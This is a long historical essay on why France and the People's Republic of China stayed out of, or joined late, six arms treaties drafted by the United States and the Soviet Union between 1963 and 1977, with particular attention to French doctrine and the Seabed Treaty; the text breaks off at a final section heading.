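# French and Chinese abstention from arms treaties drafted by the United States and the Soviet Union

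## The treaties, the drafting procedure and the dates of joining

Between 1963 and 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union drafted six arms treaties, wholly or largely between themselves, and then invited all other states to join. France, which had first tested a nuclear weapon in 1960, and the People's Republic of China, which first tested one in 1964, at first stayed outside most of them. China joined five of the six after roughly 13 to 28 years. France joined one early and two late, and never joined the other three.

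Of the six treaties, only the biological convention is strictly a disarmament treaty, because it obliges states to destroy weapons they hold. The other five are arms control treaties, which stabilize a military balance or put a place or a technique off limits, and mostly leave existing arsenals intact.

### What each treaty bans

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. PNND, a network of legislators working against nuclear weapons, explains that the treaty also forbids them anywhere else if the radioactive debris crosses the testing state's borders. Underground tests remain lawful if their debris stays within those borders. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon or other celestial bodies.

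The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer their weapons and forbids all other states to make or acquire them. CVCE's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a short guide from a research centre on European history, gives the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. France and China both met this definition, but neither signed the treaty.

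The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans states from fixing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction to the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons and requires their destruction. The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 (ENMOD) bans parties from manipulating natural processes as a weapon against one another if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe.

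### From joint draft to open treaty

Four of the six treaties followed much the same route. Each began as a joint draft, meaning a text that Washington and Moscow had agreed, or had each tabled in identical form, before other states negotiated on it. The draft went to the disarmament committee in Geneva, which the two superpowers chaired together. The committee started in 1962 with 18 seats and gained more members and a new name in 1969. The UN General Assembly then commended the text in a resolution, and the treaty opened for signature.

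The Seabed Treaty went through every stage of the drafting procedure. *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, traces it to a Maltese proposal of August 1967 to reserve the ocean floor for peaceful use. In Geneva, where the military side of the question was negotiated, the Soviet Union presented a draft on 18 March 1969 that banned all military use of the seabed beyond 12 miles. The American draft of 22 May banned only weapons of mass destruction, beyond three miles, because the United States wanted to keep its submarine surveillance systems on the ocean floor and thought that nobody could verify complete demilitarisation. After private talks, the two governments submitted a joint draft on 7 October 1969 and revised it three times as other states commented. The final text combines the American ban on weapons of mass destruction with the Soviet 12-mile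 limit.

Klein (1972), in *Désarmement ou « Arms Control »*, a French researcher's study of his own government's policy, argues that the other members could change very little. On his account, the committee could debate only what its two chairmen submitted, and it "recorded" their agreements without substantially amending them. This is a little too strong for the seabed treaty. Argentina's statement on signing, reproduced in the UK Government's *UK Depositary Status List* for that treaty, quotes the American delegate as telling the committee that the verification article had changed several times to accommodate certain delegations. Coastal states also won changes to address their worries about their rights over the continental shelf. But Klein is right that the other members did not change the superpowers' choice of which weapons to ban.

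According to *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a summary from the UN's disarmament office, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in July 1974 to hold bilateral talks on ENMOD and tabled identical drafts in August 1975. The Geneva committee then modified the text and added agreed understandings on four articles. The two governments had also tabled identical texts for the NPT in August 1967 and for the Biological Weapons Convention in August 1971, although Britain had offered the first draft of the biological convention two years earlier.

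Two treaties followed a different procedure. American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the test ban in Moscow in July 1963. Their governments signed it on 5 August and opened it to all other states on 8 August, without the Geneva committee or the Assembly having worked on the text. The Outer Space Treaty went through the United Nations committee on the peaceful uses of outer space, of which France was an active member. The US State Department's *Outer Space Treaty* describes the treaty as one of a series that began with the Antarctic Treaty, from which it borrowed ideas and wording.

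### Signature, ratification, accession

A state that signed one of these treaties became a party only after ratifying it. To ratify, the state confirmed its consent in a formal document and gave it to the depositary, the government or official that keeps the treaty's records. A state that had not signed in time could accede instead, taking on the same obligations in a single step. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were all depositaries for the first five treaties, and the UN Secretary-General is the depositary for ENMOD.

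The signing period usually ended when the treaty entered into force. The Australian government note *Signatories to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (January 1971) counts 97 governments that had signed the NPT by 5 March 1970, the day it took effect, and adds that governments that had not signed could now only accede. France signed the Outer Space Treaty on 25 September 1967, fifteen days before it entered into force, and ratified it on 5 August 1970. The UK Government's list for that treaty records both dates.

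None of the first five treaties needed France or China to take effect, so their absence could weaken a treaty but not delay it. The test ban required ratification only by its three original parties. *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, the American depositary list for the outer space treaty, gives a threshold of five ratifications, including those of the three depositaries. The biological convention required 22, again including the depositaries', and the NPT required those of the three depositaries and forty other states.

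With three depositaries, one accession can have several dates. China deposited its papers for the Outer Space Treaty in Washington on 30 December 1983 and in London on 12 January 1984. For China's accession to the NPT, a minister's answer in Hansard, the British parliamentary record (*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 1992), gives 9 March 1992, while the American list, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, gives 17 March. These differences are too small to affect the count of years.

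The name "China" is also ambiguous. Until October 1971 the government in Taipei held China's seat at the United Nations, and it signed and ratified the first five treaties as China. The Assembly vote recorded for China in favour of the Seabed Treaty was therefore cast by Taipei and doesn't show Beijing's position. When Taipei ratified the biological convention in 1973, the Soviet embassy in Washington protested that it had no right to act for China. The American list for that treaty, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*, includes the protest, Taipei's angry reply and the People's Republic's 1984 declaration that Taipei's signature and ratification were void. Beijing made similar declarations when it joined the treaties on outer space, non-proliferation and the seabed.

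### Ways of staying out

"Abstention" here loosely covers several ways a state can keep its distance from a treaty at different stages of this process. It can stay away from the negotiations, as France did in Geneva from 1962, when it declined the seat reserved for it. Klein attributes the refusal to a wish for real nuclear disarmament, negotiated among the powers directly responsible. In the Assembly, a state can abstain in the narrow sense, by recording a vote neither for nor against, or it can decline to take part in the vote. Later, it can leave the treaty unsigned, or accede only after ten or twenty years.

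The UN counts abstention and non-participation separately. The UN General Assembly's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (1976), the roll call on ENMOD, lists France among 30 abstainers and China among 12 members that did not vote. The UN prints the same blank for a delegation that refuses to vote and one that is absent, and Haiti and Honduras have blanks too. There is independent reason to read China's blank as a refusal, because Beijing was by then denouncing such treaties as collusion between the superpowers.

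A state could abstain from the same treaty in several ways. France left its Geneva seat empty while the biological convention was drafted, abstained in the General Assembly vote and did not sign during the signing period, but acceded in 1984. China took no part in the vote on ENMOD and did not sign it, but acceded in 2005. Before October 1971 the People's Republic had no vote in the General Assembly. It could still have signed the treaties, because they were open to all states and one of the places to sign was Moscow, where the Soviet government recognised the People's Republic.

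A government's vote in New York also did not determine whether it later joined the treaty. Kuwait and Panama both voted against ENMOD, but the United Nations' *Convention sur l'interdiction d'utiliser des techniques de modification de l'environnement*, the French-language page of its treaty database, shows that Kuwait acceded in 1980 and Panama in 2003. Portugal voted in favour and signed on the first day but has never ratified.

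### The record

The table gives Assembly votes in the order for, against, abstaining. If a state deposited papers in more than one capital, the table gives the earliest date. The years are counted from the day the treaty opened for signature to the day the state became a party.

| Treaty | Opened | Assembly vote | France | People's Republic of China | Years until joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
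| Partial Test Ban | 8 Aug 1963 | None before opening | Never joined | Never joined | France: never; China: never |
| Outer Space | 27 Jan 1967 | By acclamation, 19 Dec 1966 | Signed 25 Sept 1967, ratified 5 Aug 1970 | No UN seat; acceded 30 Dec 1983 | France: 3½; China: 17 |
| NPT | 1 July 1968 | 95–4–21, 12 June 1968 | Abstained; acceded 3 Aug 1992 | No UN seat; acceded 9 Mar 1992 | France: 24; China: 24 |
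| Seabed | 11 Feb 1971 | 104–2–2, 7 Dec 1970 | Abstained; never joined | No UN seat; acceded 28 Feb 1991 | France: never; China: 20 |
| Biological Weapons | 10 Apr 1972 | 110–0–1, 16 Dec 1971 | Abstained; acceded 27 Sept 1984 | Did not vote; acceded 15 Nov 1984 | France: 12; China: 13 |
| ENMOD | 18 May 1977 | 96–8–30, 10 Dec 1976 | Abstained; never joined | Did not vote; acceded 8 June 2005 | France: never; China: 28 |

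France was the only state to abstain in the vote on the biological convention. On the seabed treaty, France and Ecuador abstained, while El Salvador and Peru voted against (UN General Assembly, *Treaty on the Prohibition of the Emplacement of Nuclear Weapons*, 1970). Discontent had spread well beyond France by the time of the ENMOD vote, when Argentina, New Zealand and Pakistan were among those abstaining and Mexico voted against.

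The last column is a poor measure of reluctance. China waited 17 years to join the Outer Space Treaty and 13 to join the biological convention, but it joined them within eleven months of each other, and the waits differ almost entirely because the treaties opened at different times. The same is true of the seabed treaty and the NPT, which China joined in February 1991 and March 1992. China therefore joined the five treaties in three periods (1983–84, 1991–92 and 2005), and these periods need explaining more than the five separate delays do. France's two late accessions came close to China's, seven weeks earlier in 1984 and about five months later in 1992.

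France's choices are harder to explain. The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty seem similar, since each keeps nuclear weapons out of a place where no state had yet put them. Yet France joined the Outer Space Treaty within four years and has stayed out of the Seabed Treaty for more than fifty. Neither a general dislike of texts drafted in Washington and Moscow nor a general wish to keep every nuclear option open can explain both decisions.

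China's record is more uniform than France's. The Chinese Foreign Ministry publishes a list of the arms treaties China has joined, and five of the six are on it. The earliest nuclear entry is a protocol to the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty. The superpowers did not draft this protocol, and China signed it in August 1973, a decade before it joined any of the six. The 1963 test ban is not on the list, but in September 1996 China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which also forbids underground explosions.

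## Why France refused its seat at the Geneva disarmament talks

France left its seat empty when the Geneva committee first met in March 1962, and for as long as the United States and the Soviet Union chaired the committee together. The French government argued that the committee would not disarm anybody and that France should not join in a pretence. But France also had an interest in staying away. It had exploded its first nuclear bomb two years earlier and meant to explode more, and President Charles de Gaulle expected the talks to produce a test ban. It is hard to tell from 1962 alone whether the principle or the interest mattered more, because both were reasons to stay away. Some later cases are better tests because the two conflicted.

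### The argument

French ministers and diplomats made their case in pieces between 1959 and 1971. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Disarmament means getting rid of nuclear weapons and of the missiles, aircraft and ships that deliver them.
2. A measure that leaves those arsenals alone, such as a halt to testing, is not disarmament. It fixes the lead of the states that are already armed.
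3. A committee that the two superpowers chair can only record what they have agreed between themselves, and they agree only on measures of that sort.
4. A government that sits on the committee lends its approval to the resulting inequality.
5. Therefore France should not sit on it.

In an internal note of March 1963, *Position française sur le désarmement*, the French foreign ministry argued that disarmament should start with delivery vehicles because nobody could verify stocks of bombs any longer. The stocks had grown so large that a state could hide a few tonnes of fissile material, the explosive core of the weapon, and gain a decisive advantage. Even a large and honest cut would leave enough to annihilate vast territories. Inspectors could still check missiles and aircraft, though the ministry warned that mobile missiles would soon make this harder. A test ban would reduce neither bombs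 nor delivery vehicles. It would freeze nuclear forces at their existing level, which would favour the powers with large arsenals over France, then the only newcomer.

France therefore distinguished disarmament from arms control, a phrase that Klein leaves in English in his French text. In his account, the superpowers wanted to steady the balance of terror between them, and their treaties disarmed only countries that had nothing to give up. The French did not invent this contrast. In the same note, the ministry complained that Soviet negotiators liked to accuse the Western powers of wanting mere "control of arms", a kind of legal espionage, instead of real disarmament.

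French officials did not adequately defend their view that sitting on the committee meant approving its results. Ethiopia had a seat in Geneva, and its delegate still made nearly the same complaint as France. The United Nations' *General Assembly Twenty-Fourth Session Official Records, First Committee* (1969) records him telling that committee, which deals with disarmament, in December 1969 that the prevailing practice was to "disarm non-armed States" and to clear nuclear weapons from places where nobody was likely to put them. A nuclear power would admittedly have been in a different position, since other members would have pressed it to accept limits on its own weapons. Klein thought France was unlikely to agree to appear in Geneva as the accused while it was still testing in the Pacific, but that reason concerns France's interests, not whether membership implies approval.

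### From Moch's proposal to the empty chair

The idea of starting with delivery vehicles seems to have come largely from Jules Moch, who represented France in disarmament talks through the 1950s. According to Klein, Moch proposed on 22 October 1959 that states first stop adding to their vehicles and then stop making and possessing them. He thought missile technology would soon pass a "point of no return" after which inspection could guarantee nothing. De Gaulle adopted the proposal at a press conference on 10 November and promised that France would apply the rule at once if the United Nations brought the vehicles under international control.

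France did take its seat in an earlier Geneva committee, made up of five states from each of the two alliances, and argued for the plan there in 1960. The Soviet government reacted quite favourably, then produced its own version, which would have eliminated every nuclear delivery vehicle at the very start and tied this to closing foreign military bases. The French ministry disowned the Soviet version.

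In *Télégramme de Maurice Couve de Murville à Hervé Alphand*, the foreign minister, Couve de Murville (1961), described the next version of the French plan to his ambassador in Washington, warning that the cabinet had not yet discussed it. States would immediately ban weapons of mass destruction from orbit, announce rocket launches in advance and accept ceilings on their missiles, aircraft, ships and submarines. Reductions would follow once inspection worked. He left complete disarmament to a second phase, which he called desirable but improbable. A ceiling on missiles is arms control by France's own definition, so in private the ministry was ready to begin with the kind of measure that France criticised in public. But it opposed any halt to tests or weapons production unless the superpowers converted a substantial part of their existing stocks to peaceful use from the outset, which they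 were not offering to do.

In a letter of 6 February 1962 to Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, de Gaulle explained why he expected nothing from the new committee. The text survives in a secret telegram, *Télégramme de Maurice Couve de Murville à Hervé Alphand* (1962). De Gaulle wrote that the committee's origin in the General Assembly and its membership marked it with "demagogy" and "irresponsibility", but he did not mention the two chairmen. The Ministère des Affaires étrangères gave much the same explanation a year later, saying that France had not agreed to sit because large assemblies encourage declarations and outbidding, and serious negotiation needs a small group.

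De Gaulle addressed the matter publicly on 15 May 1962. In *Conférence de presse de Charles de Gaulle* (1962), he first observed that two powers could destroy whole nations within hours, and he named a modern national force among the aims of French policy. In a passage on Geneva that Klein reports, he said that France could not endorse a test ban that would confirm the monopoly of the nuclear powers and obstruct French military policy. He also did not think that France could persuade the two powers to disarm, so he saw no reason to join a gathering that could only moan, like the chorus of old men in an ancient tragedy. He was right to doubt the talks. The committee's main task was to write a treaty on general and complete disarmament, but that work stopped in 1964 after a preamble and four articles.

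The complaint about the chairmen was prominent by October 1971, when Senator Henri Caillavet asked why France was still staying away. Maurice Schumann, by then foreign minister, answered that the two superpowers controlled the committee, and he cited the draft convention on biological weapons. France and the non-aligned members had wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together. The Soviet Union had wanted this too, until in March 1971 it accepted the British and American view that biological weapons should be banned first. The committee then recorded the compromise over the others' objections. Schumann added that the committee could become an instrument of real disarmament only if it was reformed and China took part.

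The emphasis of France's official reason had changed considerably. In 1962 France objected mainly that too many countries without nuclear weapons sat on the committee, and in 1971 that two countries with nuclear weapons ran it. These objections are compatible, but they call for opposite remedies. In the early 1960s France preferred a meeting of the four nuclear powers, later five with China, which would have been more exclusive than the committee it was boycotting. French officials argued that only states that possess nuclear weapons can agree to give them up. Even so, France was objecting to the privilege of two countries rather than to privilege itself. Klein adds that when France first suggested the four-power talks, it offered no plan for them. The Soviet Union proposed a five-power conference in 1971, but China turned it down.

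### The 1963 test ban

On 29 July 1963, a week before the Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed in Moscow, de Gaulle announced that France would stay out. According to Time's *Cold War*, he found the agreement so innocuous that it could not inconvenience anybody, "and in any case, not us", and he promised that nothing would divert France from arming itself as the other powers had. In October, in a speech that Klein quotes, Couve de Murville told the National Assembly that France was the only country the ban would hurt. He said that signing was a "purely platonic" gesture for every other state, with or without the bomb, but would have required France to sacrifice a fundamental part of its defence. The two remarks are consistent because the treaty would harm France only if France signed it.

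It is less clear how much signing the 1963 treaty would have harmed the French nuclear programme. According to the State Department's *Telegram 1235 from Paris, September 5*, Couve de Murville told the Americans in 1961 that France intended to test underground the following spring. He said it planned no atmospheric tests for the foreseeable future, and probably none until it was ready to try a hydrogen bomb, which he thought was a long way off. The treaty still allowed underground tests, so if French plans had not changed by 1963, signing would not have stopped the programme at once. It would have blocked the expected route to the hydrogen bomb, which was a serious consequence but a smaller one than Couve de Murville suggested to the Assembly.

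Klein concludes that national defence was probably decisive in this case, and de Gaulle's letter to Macmillan supports him. De Gaulle wrote that France would not join a test ban if the large nuclear stockpiles remained, and that Macmillan knew why. De Gaulle had no objection to Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union giving up their own tests.

The French argument against a test ban was older than de Gaulle's presidency. Moch had told the disarmament talks in London in 1957 that a ban was an illusion if states went on producing fissile material and kept their stocks. In March 1960 he argued that a ban would preserve discrimination in favour of the powers that had already tested enough. De Gaulle inherited this argument, but it may still have been self-interested, because the governments of the 1950s had also been working towards a bomb, and he built on their work. Governments seem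 to consider test bans discriminatory roughly until they no longer need to test. Britain raised similar objections in 1957, before it had finished its own tests, and accepted a ban once it had the data for its deterrent.

The French were right that the test ban was not disarmament, even though the argument served their own interests. As Klein points out, the United States and the Soviet Union had already learned what they needed from tests in the atmosphere, and the US Congress made an active underground programme a condition of ratification. The pace of testing did not slow. Klein judged that the treaty worked mainly as a measure against pollution, and the delegate of Ceylon, in the same United Nations debate of December 1969, also maintained that it had not affected the development of new nuclear weapons. But a ban on fallout could still be worthwhile, and the French government approved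 of the agreement for every other country.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty in the French archives

The NPT is a better test of French motives, because France could have joined without giving up any weapons. It qualified as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's terms, so the need to protect its weapons programme was not what kept it out. France also did not want other countries to acquire the bomb, and in 1968 it promised to behave as if it had joined.

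French diplomats also stayed out of the drafting. In *Télégramme de Maurice Couve de Murville à Jean-Marc Boegner*, Couve de Murville (1967) told his representative at the European Communities that France would not discuss the terms of a treaty it did not intend to sign, and did not wish to influence its partners' decisions. But he did take a position on procedure. The United States had asked the European Commission for its opinion on the article about inspections, and he expected the Commission to reply that it had no standing to give one.

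French officials set out their reasons in a confidential Ministry of Foreign Affairs paper of 3 April 1968, *The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968). They thought West Germany had an exceptional place in the negotiation because the main Soviet aim was to make the Germans renounce nuclear weapons for good. They noted that most non-nuclear states favoured the treaty but were frustrated at their small part in it. They said the main reason for French reservations was the joint American and Soviet effort to consolidate the existing balance "under their dual control". France would not help to build an arrangement that strengthened nuclear monopolies and legalised discrimination between states without being a real measure of disarmament.

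The Wilson Center, which published the translation, treats the German question as a factor in the French attitude, and its summary adds that the treaty would deepen West Germany's dependence on France. The officials did not write down this motive, though it is plausible. They discussed Germany as an explanation for Soviet and American conduct.

In public, French leaders gave much the same reasons. Klein quotes Georges Pompidou, then prime minister, telling the National Assembly in April 1967 that it would be a mockery for the two over-armed powers to organise everybody else's disarmament, and that the disarmed would have to huddle in two blocs under one wing or the other. When Armand Bérard explained the French abstention to the General Assembly in June 1968, he too objected to confirming the monopoly of the states that happened to have the weapon. It seems unlikely that the ministry would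 have used the charge of dual control as a pretext with its own diplomats, so the French probably meant what they said, at least on the NPT.

France's interest in its civil nuclear industry also played a smaller part. Klein reports that France refused to put the industry under inspection by both Euratom (the European atomic energy community) and the International Atomic Energy Agency, an arrangement its European partners were negotiating. In September 1971 France used the occasion to remove from Euratom's control all its installations that did not run on foreign fuel.

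The ministry's paper also contains good evidence on whether the Geneva committee could do more than record the superpowers' decisions. When the superpowers submitted their draft in August 1967, they left the article on inspections blank. Sweden filed its own text within a week, and the two chairmen, afraid that the committee would take up the question, asked the members not to discuss it. The chairmen presented their finished article the following January. But the members did obtain a promise of good-faith negotiations on nuclear disarmament, a 25-year term and a review conference after five years. India and Sweden also tried, but failed, to make the treaty's survival depend on progress in disarmament.

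By its own standards, France's absence looks hardest to justify on the link between non-proliferation and disarmament. France considered that link essential, and India and Sweden were asking for it without the support of any nuclear power. France might not have changed the result, but its officials took pride in having "scrupulously abstained" from the negotiations wherever they took place. After the vote in New York, the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1968) dismissed the late concessions as "more apparent than real" and said that many non-nuclear delegations seemed to agree with French arguments without daring to make them. This is a flattering account by diplomats of their own side, but if it is true, those delegations could have used France's support at the talks. At the United Nations in 1969, Pakistan's delegate called the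 absence of France and China from the negotiations a "serious impediment" to their success.

### Agreements that France accepted

France joined some treaties that removed no weapons, so the removal of weapons was not its only test. Klein notes that it joined the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, both of which keep arms out of places that were newly open to human activity. The ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit had been the first item in the plan Couve de Murville sent to Washington in 1961. France had wanted that ban together with missile ceilings and inspection, but accepted it without them.

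France's response to SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, is harder to reconcile with the doctrine. The two governments began talking in secret in Helsinki in November 1969, with nobody else present. In May 1972 they signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an agreement freezing offensive missiles for five years. SALT was purely arms control and excluded other countries more completely than the Geneva talks did, yet France welcomed it. The cabinet's spokesman explained in November 1969 that the talks concerned the armaments of these two countries and not those of others. When the agreements came, the government noted "with interest" that they did not limit the freedom of third countries.

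Klein observes that France also had a military reason to be pleased. A medium-sized nuclear force deters only if its missiles can get through, and the treaty limited the interceptors that might have stopped them. But Michel Debré, the defence minister, worried that a stable balance between the two superpowers might make a war confined to Europe more likely, or lead the Americans to withdraw. France never treated the agreements as contrary to disarmament, but it did not regard them as a step towards it either.

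France, then, objected to terms that bound other countries while leaving the two superpowers as strong as before, not to partial measures or superpower drafting in themselves. This respectable principle explains its positions on SALT, outer space, the test ban and the NPT better than the slogan that only disarmament counts. It doesn't explain France's position on the biological convention, which imposed the same duties on all its parties. France objected there to the lack of verification and the separate treatment of chemical weapons.

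France also did not always act on the doctrine when the superpowers were not involved. The French foreign ministry held in 1963 that nuclear-free zones were a matter for the states of the region. Latin American states created such a zone in 1967, but by 1972 France had signed neither of the two protocols open to it, while Britain had signed both and the United States one. The French delegation did not explain its votes on the protocols in 1970 and 1971. Klein supposes that the French government did not want international inspectors in Martinique, Guadeloupe and French Guiana. In 1968 France also called for a world agreement on the arms trade while it was becoming the third-largest arms exporter.

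### Critics at home

De Gaulle had adopted Moch's arguments about disarmament, but Moch wanted France to make them in Geneva. In *Le Monde* of 8 March 1962, days before the Geneva committee opened, he published an article, "Une erreur", on the French refusal. He later approved of the government's 1968 statement of its disarmament doctrine but still regretted France's absence from the talks and the direction of its military policy.

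The left-wing opposition was harsher, denouncing the policy as "all or nothing" and an alibi for a government that did not want to limit arms at all. When the National Assembly debated a national ban on biological weapons in May 1972, the Communist deputy Louis Odru and the Socialist Daniel Benoist voted for the ban but deplored France's absence from Geneva. Three senators, one of them a centrist, proposed amendments tying the law to accession to the international convention, but the Senate ruled the amendments out of order. The Senate's foreign affairs and defence committee also questioned the government's objections to the convention. That summer the Communists and Socialists promised in their common programme to return to the negotiations, sign the treaties and give up the nuclear strike force.

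Klein sympathised with the diagnosis more than with either side's policy. He found the French doctrine coherent and thought ten years of meagre results had borne it out, but he observed that the initiatives to revive the talks were not coming from Paris. He also doubted that a French return would break the deadlock, or that France, having spent so much on a deterrent, would give it up before bargaining with it. He again liked Moch's proposal best. In March 1972 Moch suggested replacing the Geneva committee with a disarmament council of at most thirty members, under a chairman who changed every month. The council would begin with simple measures that inspectors could easily verify and leave nuclear weapons to the later stages. This reversed the order of Moch's 1959 proposal and, as Klein pointed out, would have let France keep a minimal nuclear force until the end.

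## France's objections to the Seabed Treaty

On 7 December 1970 the General Assembly commended the Seabed Treaty by 104 votes to two. El Salvador and Peru voted against, Ecuador and France abstained, and another 19 members did not vote. Five governments explained their votes that afternoon. France did not, but its delegate had given its reasons in committee four weeks earlier.

The treaty banned nuclear weapons from the seabed, where there were none, so signing it would not have required France to cancel a test or remove a weapon. France's refusal to sign is therefore harder to explain than its refusal to sign the test ban.

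### The French case

The French government had doubts about a seabed treaty before anyone had drafted one. In a memorandum of August 1968, summarised by Klein, it promised to give the UN committee on the seabed its views, but doubted that states could agree on a separate measure for the ocean floor because disarmament was "a global matter". In October Michel Debré, then foreign minister, told the Assembly that comprehensive disarmament should be extended by serious agreements on the peaceful use of space and the seabed. He seems to have seen such agreements as a supplement to disarmament, not a way of starting it.

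The seabed committee held five extra meetings in November 1969 to discuss the joint draft. Chayet, the French representative, told the committee that the draft was not a disarmament measure and that its rules on checking compliance were discriminatory. Klein evidently agreed about the rules, since he describes the draft as leaving control to the goodwill of the great powers.

The superpowers' later revisions did not satisfy France. Its delegate Mattéi addressed the Assembly's First Committee on 9 November 1970. His main objections were that the treaty did not reserve the seabed exclusively for peaceful purposes, took too little account of what coastal states needed in order to defend the shallows off their shores, and had no truly international system of control.

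Mattéi also said that France instead wanted each coastal state to have a reserved zone where it could carry on military activities and organise its defence as it pleased. The zone would cover the shallows off its coast, out to a limit that states had yet to agree on but that would be at least twelve miles. No military activity of any kind would be allowed beyond that limit.

### A stronger ban or a weaker one

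The French plan set much stronger limits on the deep ocean floor than the treaty did. It would have removed conventional mines and listening devices, including the American submarine surveillance systems, as well as nuclear weapons.

Mattéi's proposal was weaker than the treaty nearer the shore. Between twelve miles and the outer edge of the French zone, the treaty forbids every party to install nuclear weapons. Mattéi would have let the coastal state defend itself there as it pleased, and the passage Klein quotes makes no exception for nuclear weapons. Within twelve miles the two texts differed little, because the treaty also leaves the coastal state free there.

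How much weaker the plan was depends on the zone's limit, which Mattéi left open. A zone defined by shallow water could have covered the whole bed of a sea as shallow as the English Channel. France was also beginning to favour wide coastal rights for purposes other than defence. According to *La doctrine française en matière de droit de la mer*, a history of French policy on the law of the sea, the French delegation announced in Geneva in 1971 that it wanted the continental shelf to end 200 miles from the coast. Nothing shows that Mattéi had such a distance in mind, but a military zone of that width would have been more than sixteen times as wide as the treaty's.

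France wanted a ban that was stronger in some respects and weaker in others, a combination that suited it. Strengthening the ban would have disadvantaged the United States most, while the weaker terms would have protected states with long coasts and shallow waters.

The Soviet draft of March 1969 had already proposed much the same as the stronger part. But on 19 August the Soviet Union made a counter-proposal that Washington considered a substantial move towards its own position, according to the US State Department's *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State*. The Americans guessed that Moscow wanted a realistic agreement to show that it took seriously the promise in the NPT to negotiate on disarmament. The Soviet Union had therefore already given up its proposal for complete demilitarisation when Chayet spoke in November.

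France's absence from the Geneva talks mattered more than usual here. For five months the Soviet co-chairman had been proposing something close to what France wanted. Had France attended, it could have supported the proposal while the question was still open, though this would probably not have changed the result, given how much the Americans valued their surveillance systems.

### The first objection: peaceful use

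Article I covers weapons of mass destruction and the installations designed for them, but not conventional weapons or other military equipment. Mattéi was therefore right that the treaty did not reserve the seabed for peaceful use, and its supporters hardly denied it. In February 1971, a member of the House of Lords asked whether Malta had wanted to exclude all implements of war. The minister replied that agreement had to rest on common ground and "this is as far as this Treaty has gone" (Hansard (1971)).

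The minister pointed to Article V, in which the parties promise to negotiate further measures against an arms race on the seabed. The superpowers had added it during the revisions. France was right not to rely on that promise. The Académie de marine's 2021–22 study, *Traité de désarmement sur le fond des mers et des océans (1971)*, observes that nobody has since devised another such instrument for the international seabed.

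France had already joined the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests and so comes much closer to the full demilitarisation Mattéi wanted. But it had also ratified the Outer Space Treaty, which does not ban military satellites, only three months before he complained that the Seabed Treaty stopped short of that goal. Incomplete demilitarisation therefore cannot have been enough by itself to keep France out of a treaty.

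### The second objection: coastal defence

France's complaint about coastal defence is the weakest of the three when read against the treaty's text. Article I exempts the coastal state within a twelve-mile zone, which Article II defines by reference to a 1958 convention on territorial waters, so France could lawfully have put even nuclear weapons there. Beyond twelve miles, the treaty would have barred France only from installing weapons of mass destruction and would still have allowed conventional mines and sensors.

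The objection has a few possible explanations. Mattéi may have been defending his own plan more than attacking the treaty, since states that demilitarise the deep seabed completely do need a generous zone for their ordinary defences. France may also have worried about other countries' equipment, because the treaty does not stop a foreign navy from placing non-nuclear devices on the French continental shelf. Or it may have wanted to keep the option of placing nuclear weapons in the shallows beyond twelve miles.

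The last reading is the least flattering, and the evidence for it is thin. Klein's and the Académie's accounts of the treaty do not mention any French plan for such weapons. Still, it is the only reading on which the treaty's actual prohibition would have restricted France's own defences.

Other states shared the concern about coastal rights, though usually for different reasons. The UN General Assembly's *Addendum to the Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses* (1970) covers the meetings where Chayet spoke and lists several such concerns without naming the critics. Some delegations thought the reference to the 1958 convention unnecessary, since most countries had not joined it. Others wanted the coastal state to take part in any inspection on its continental shelf. The document also records a suggestion, almost the reverse of the French one, that the treaty's wording should not imply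 that coastal states were expected to put weapons in the exempted zone.

### The third objection: control

The draft treaty's verification provisions changed between the two French speeches. Ethiopia had been among the critics in 1969, but on 6 November 1970, three days before Mattéi spoke, its delegate told the First Committee that the revised Article III relieved the concern about the article's "discriminatory overtone" (UN General Assembly (1970)). Any party, large or small, could now check compliance by its own means, with another party's help, or through international procedures within the United Nations.

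Under the article, a party may first observe what others do on the seabed beyond twelve miles, provided that it doesn't interfere. If it has doubts, it consults the state responsible, and other parties may join in. If the doubts persist, the parties are to cooperate on further checks, which can include inspecting the installation. As a last resort, a party may refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

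The treaty gives every party the same formal rights and lets a small state ask for help, which answers part of Chayet's complaint. It doesn't answer Mattéi's, because it creates no international inspectorate and leaves the procedures within the United Nations undefined. In the Académie's judgement, only states with nuclear means could carry out checks in practice, and this inequality soured relations among the parties from the early years. The Security Council could not remedy this, since both superpowers had a veto there.

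France also had a veto, and by the Académie's description it was one of the states able to do the checking. The inequality it objected to therefore mostly hurt other states. This suggests that the objection was sincere, but the objection does little to explain what France stood to lose.

The French position was also in tension with a formula that French negotiators had used in the 1950s, which Klein quotes: no disarmament without control, no control without disarmament, but all the disarmament that can currently be controlled. The United States argued that launching sites for nuclear weapons on the seabed would be large, elaborate and hard to hide, and that searching for every kind of weapon would raise almost insuperable problems. If that was correct, a nuclear ban was roughly the part of the French plan that states could verify, and under the formula France should have accepted it. Mattéi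 wanted a much wider ban and stricter control, but the passage that Klein quotes doesn't explain how inspectors would have verified such a ban. France could reply that banning weapons nobody had installed was not disarmament, but then no improvement to Article III would have met its objection.

### Critics who voted yes

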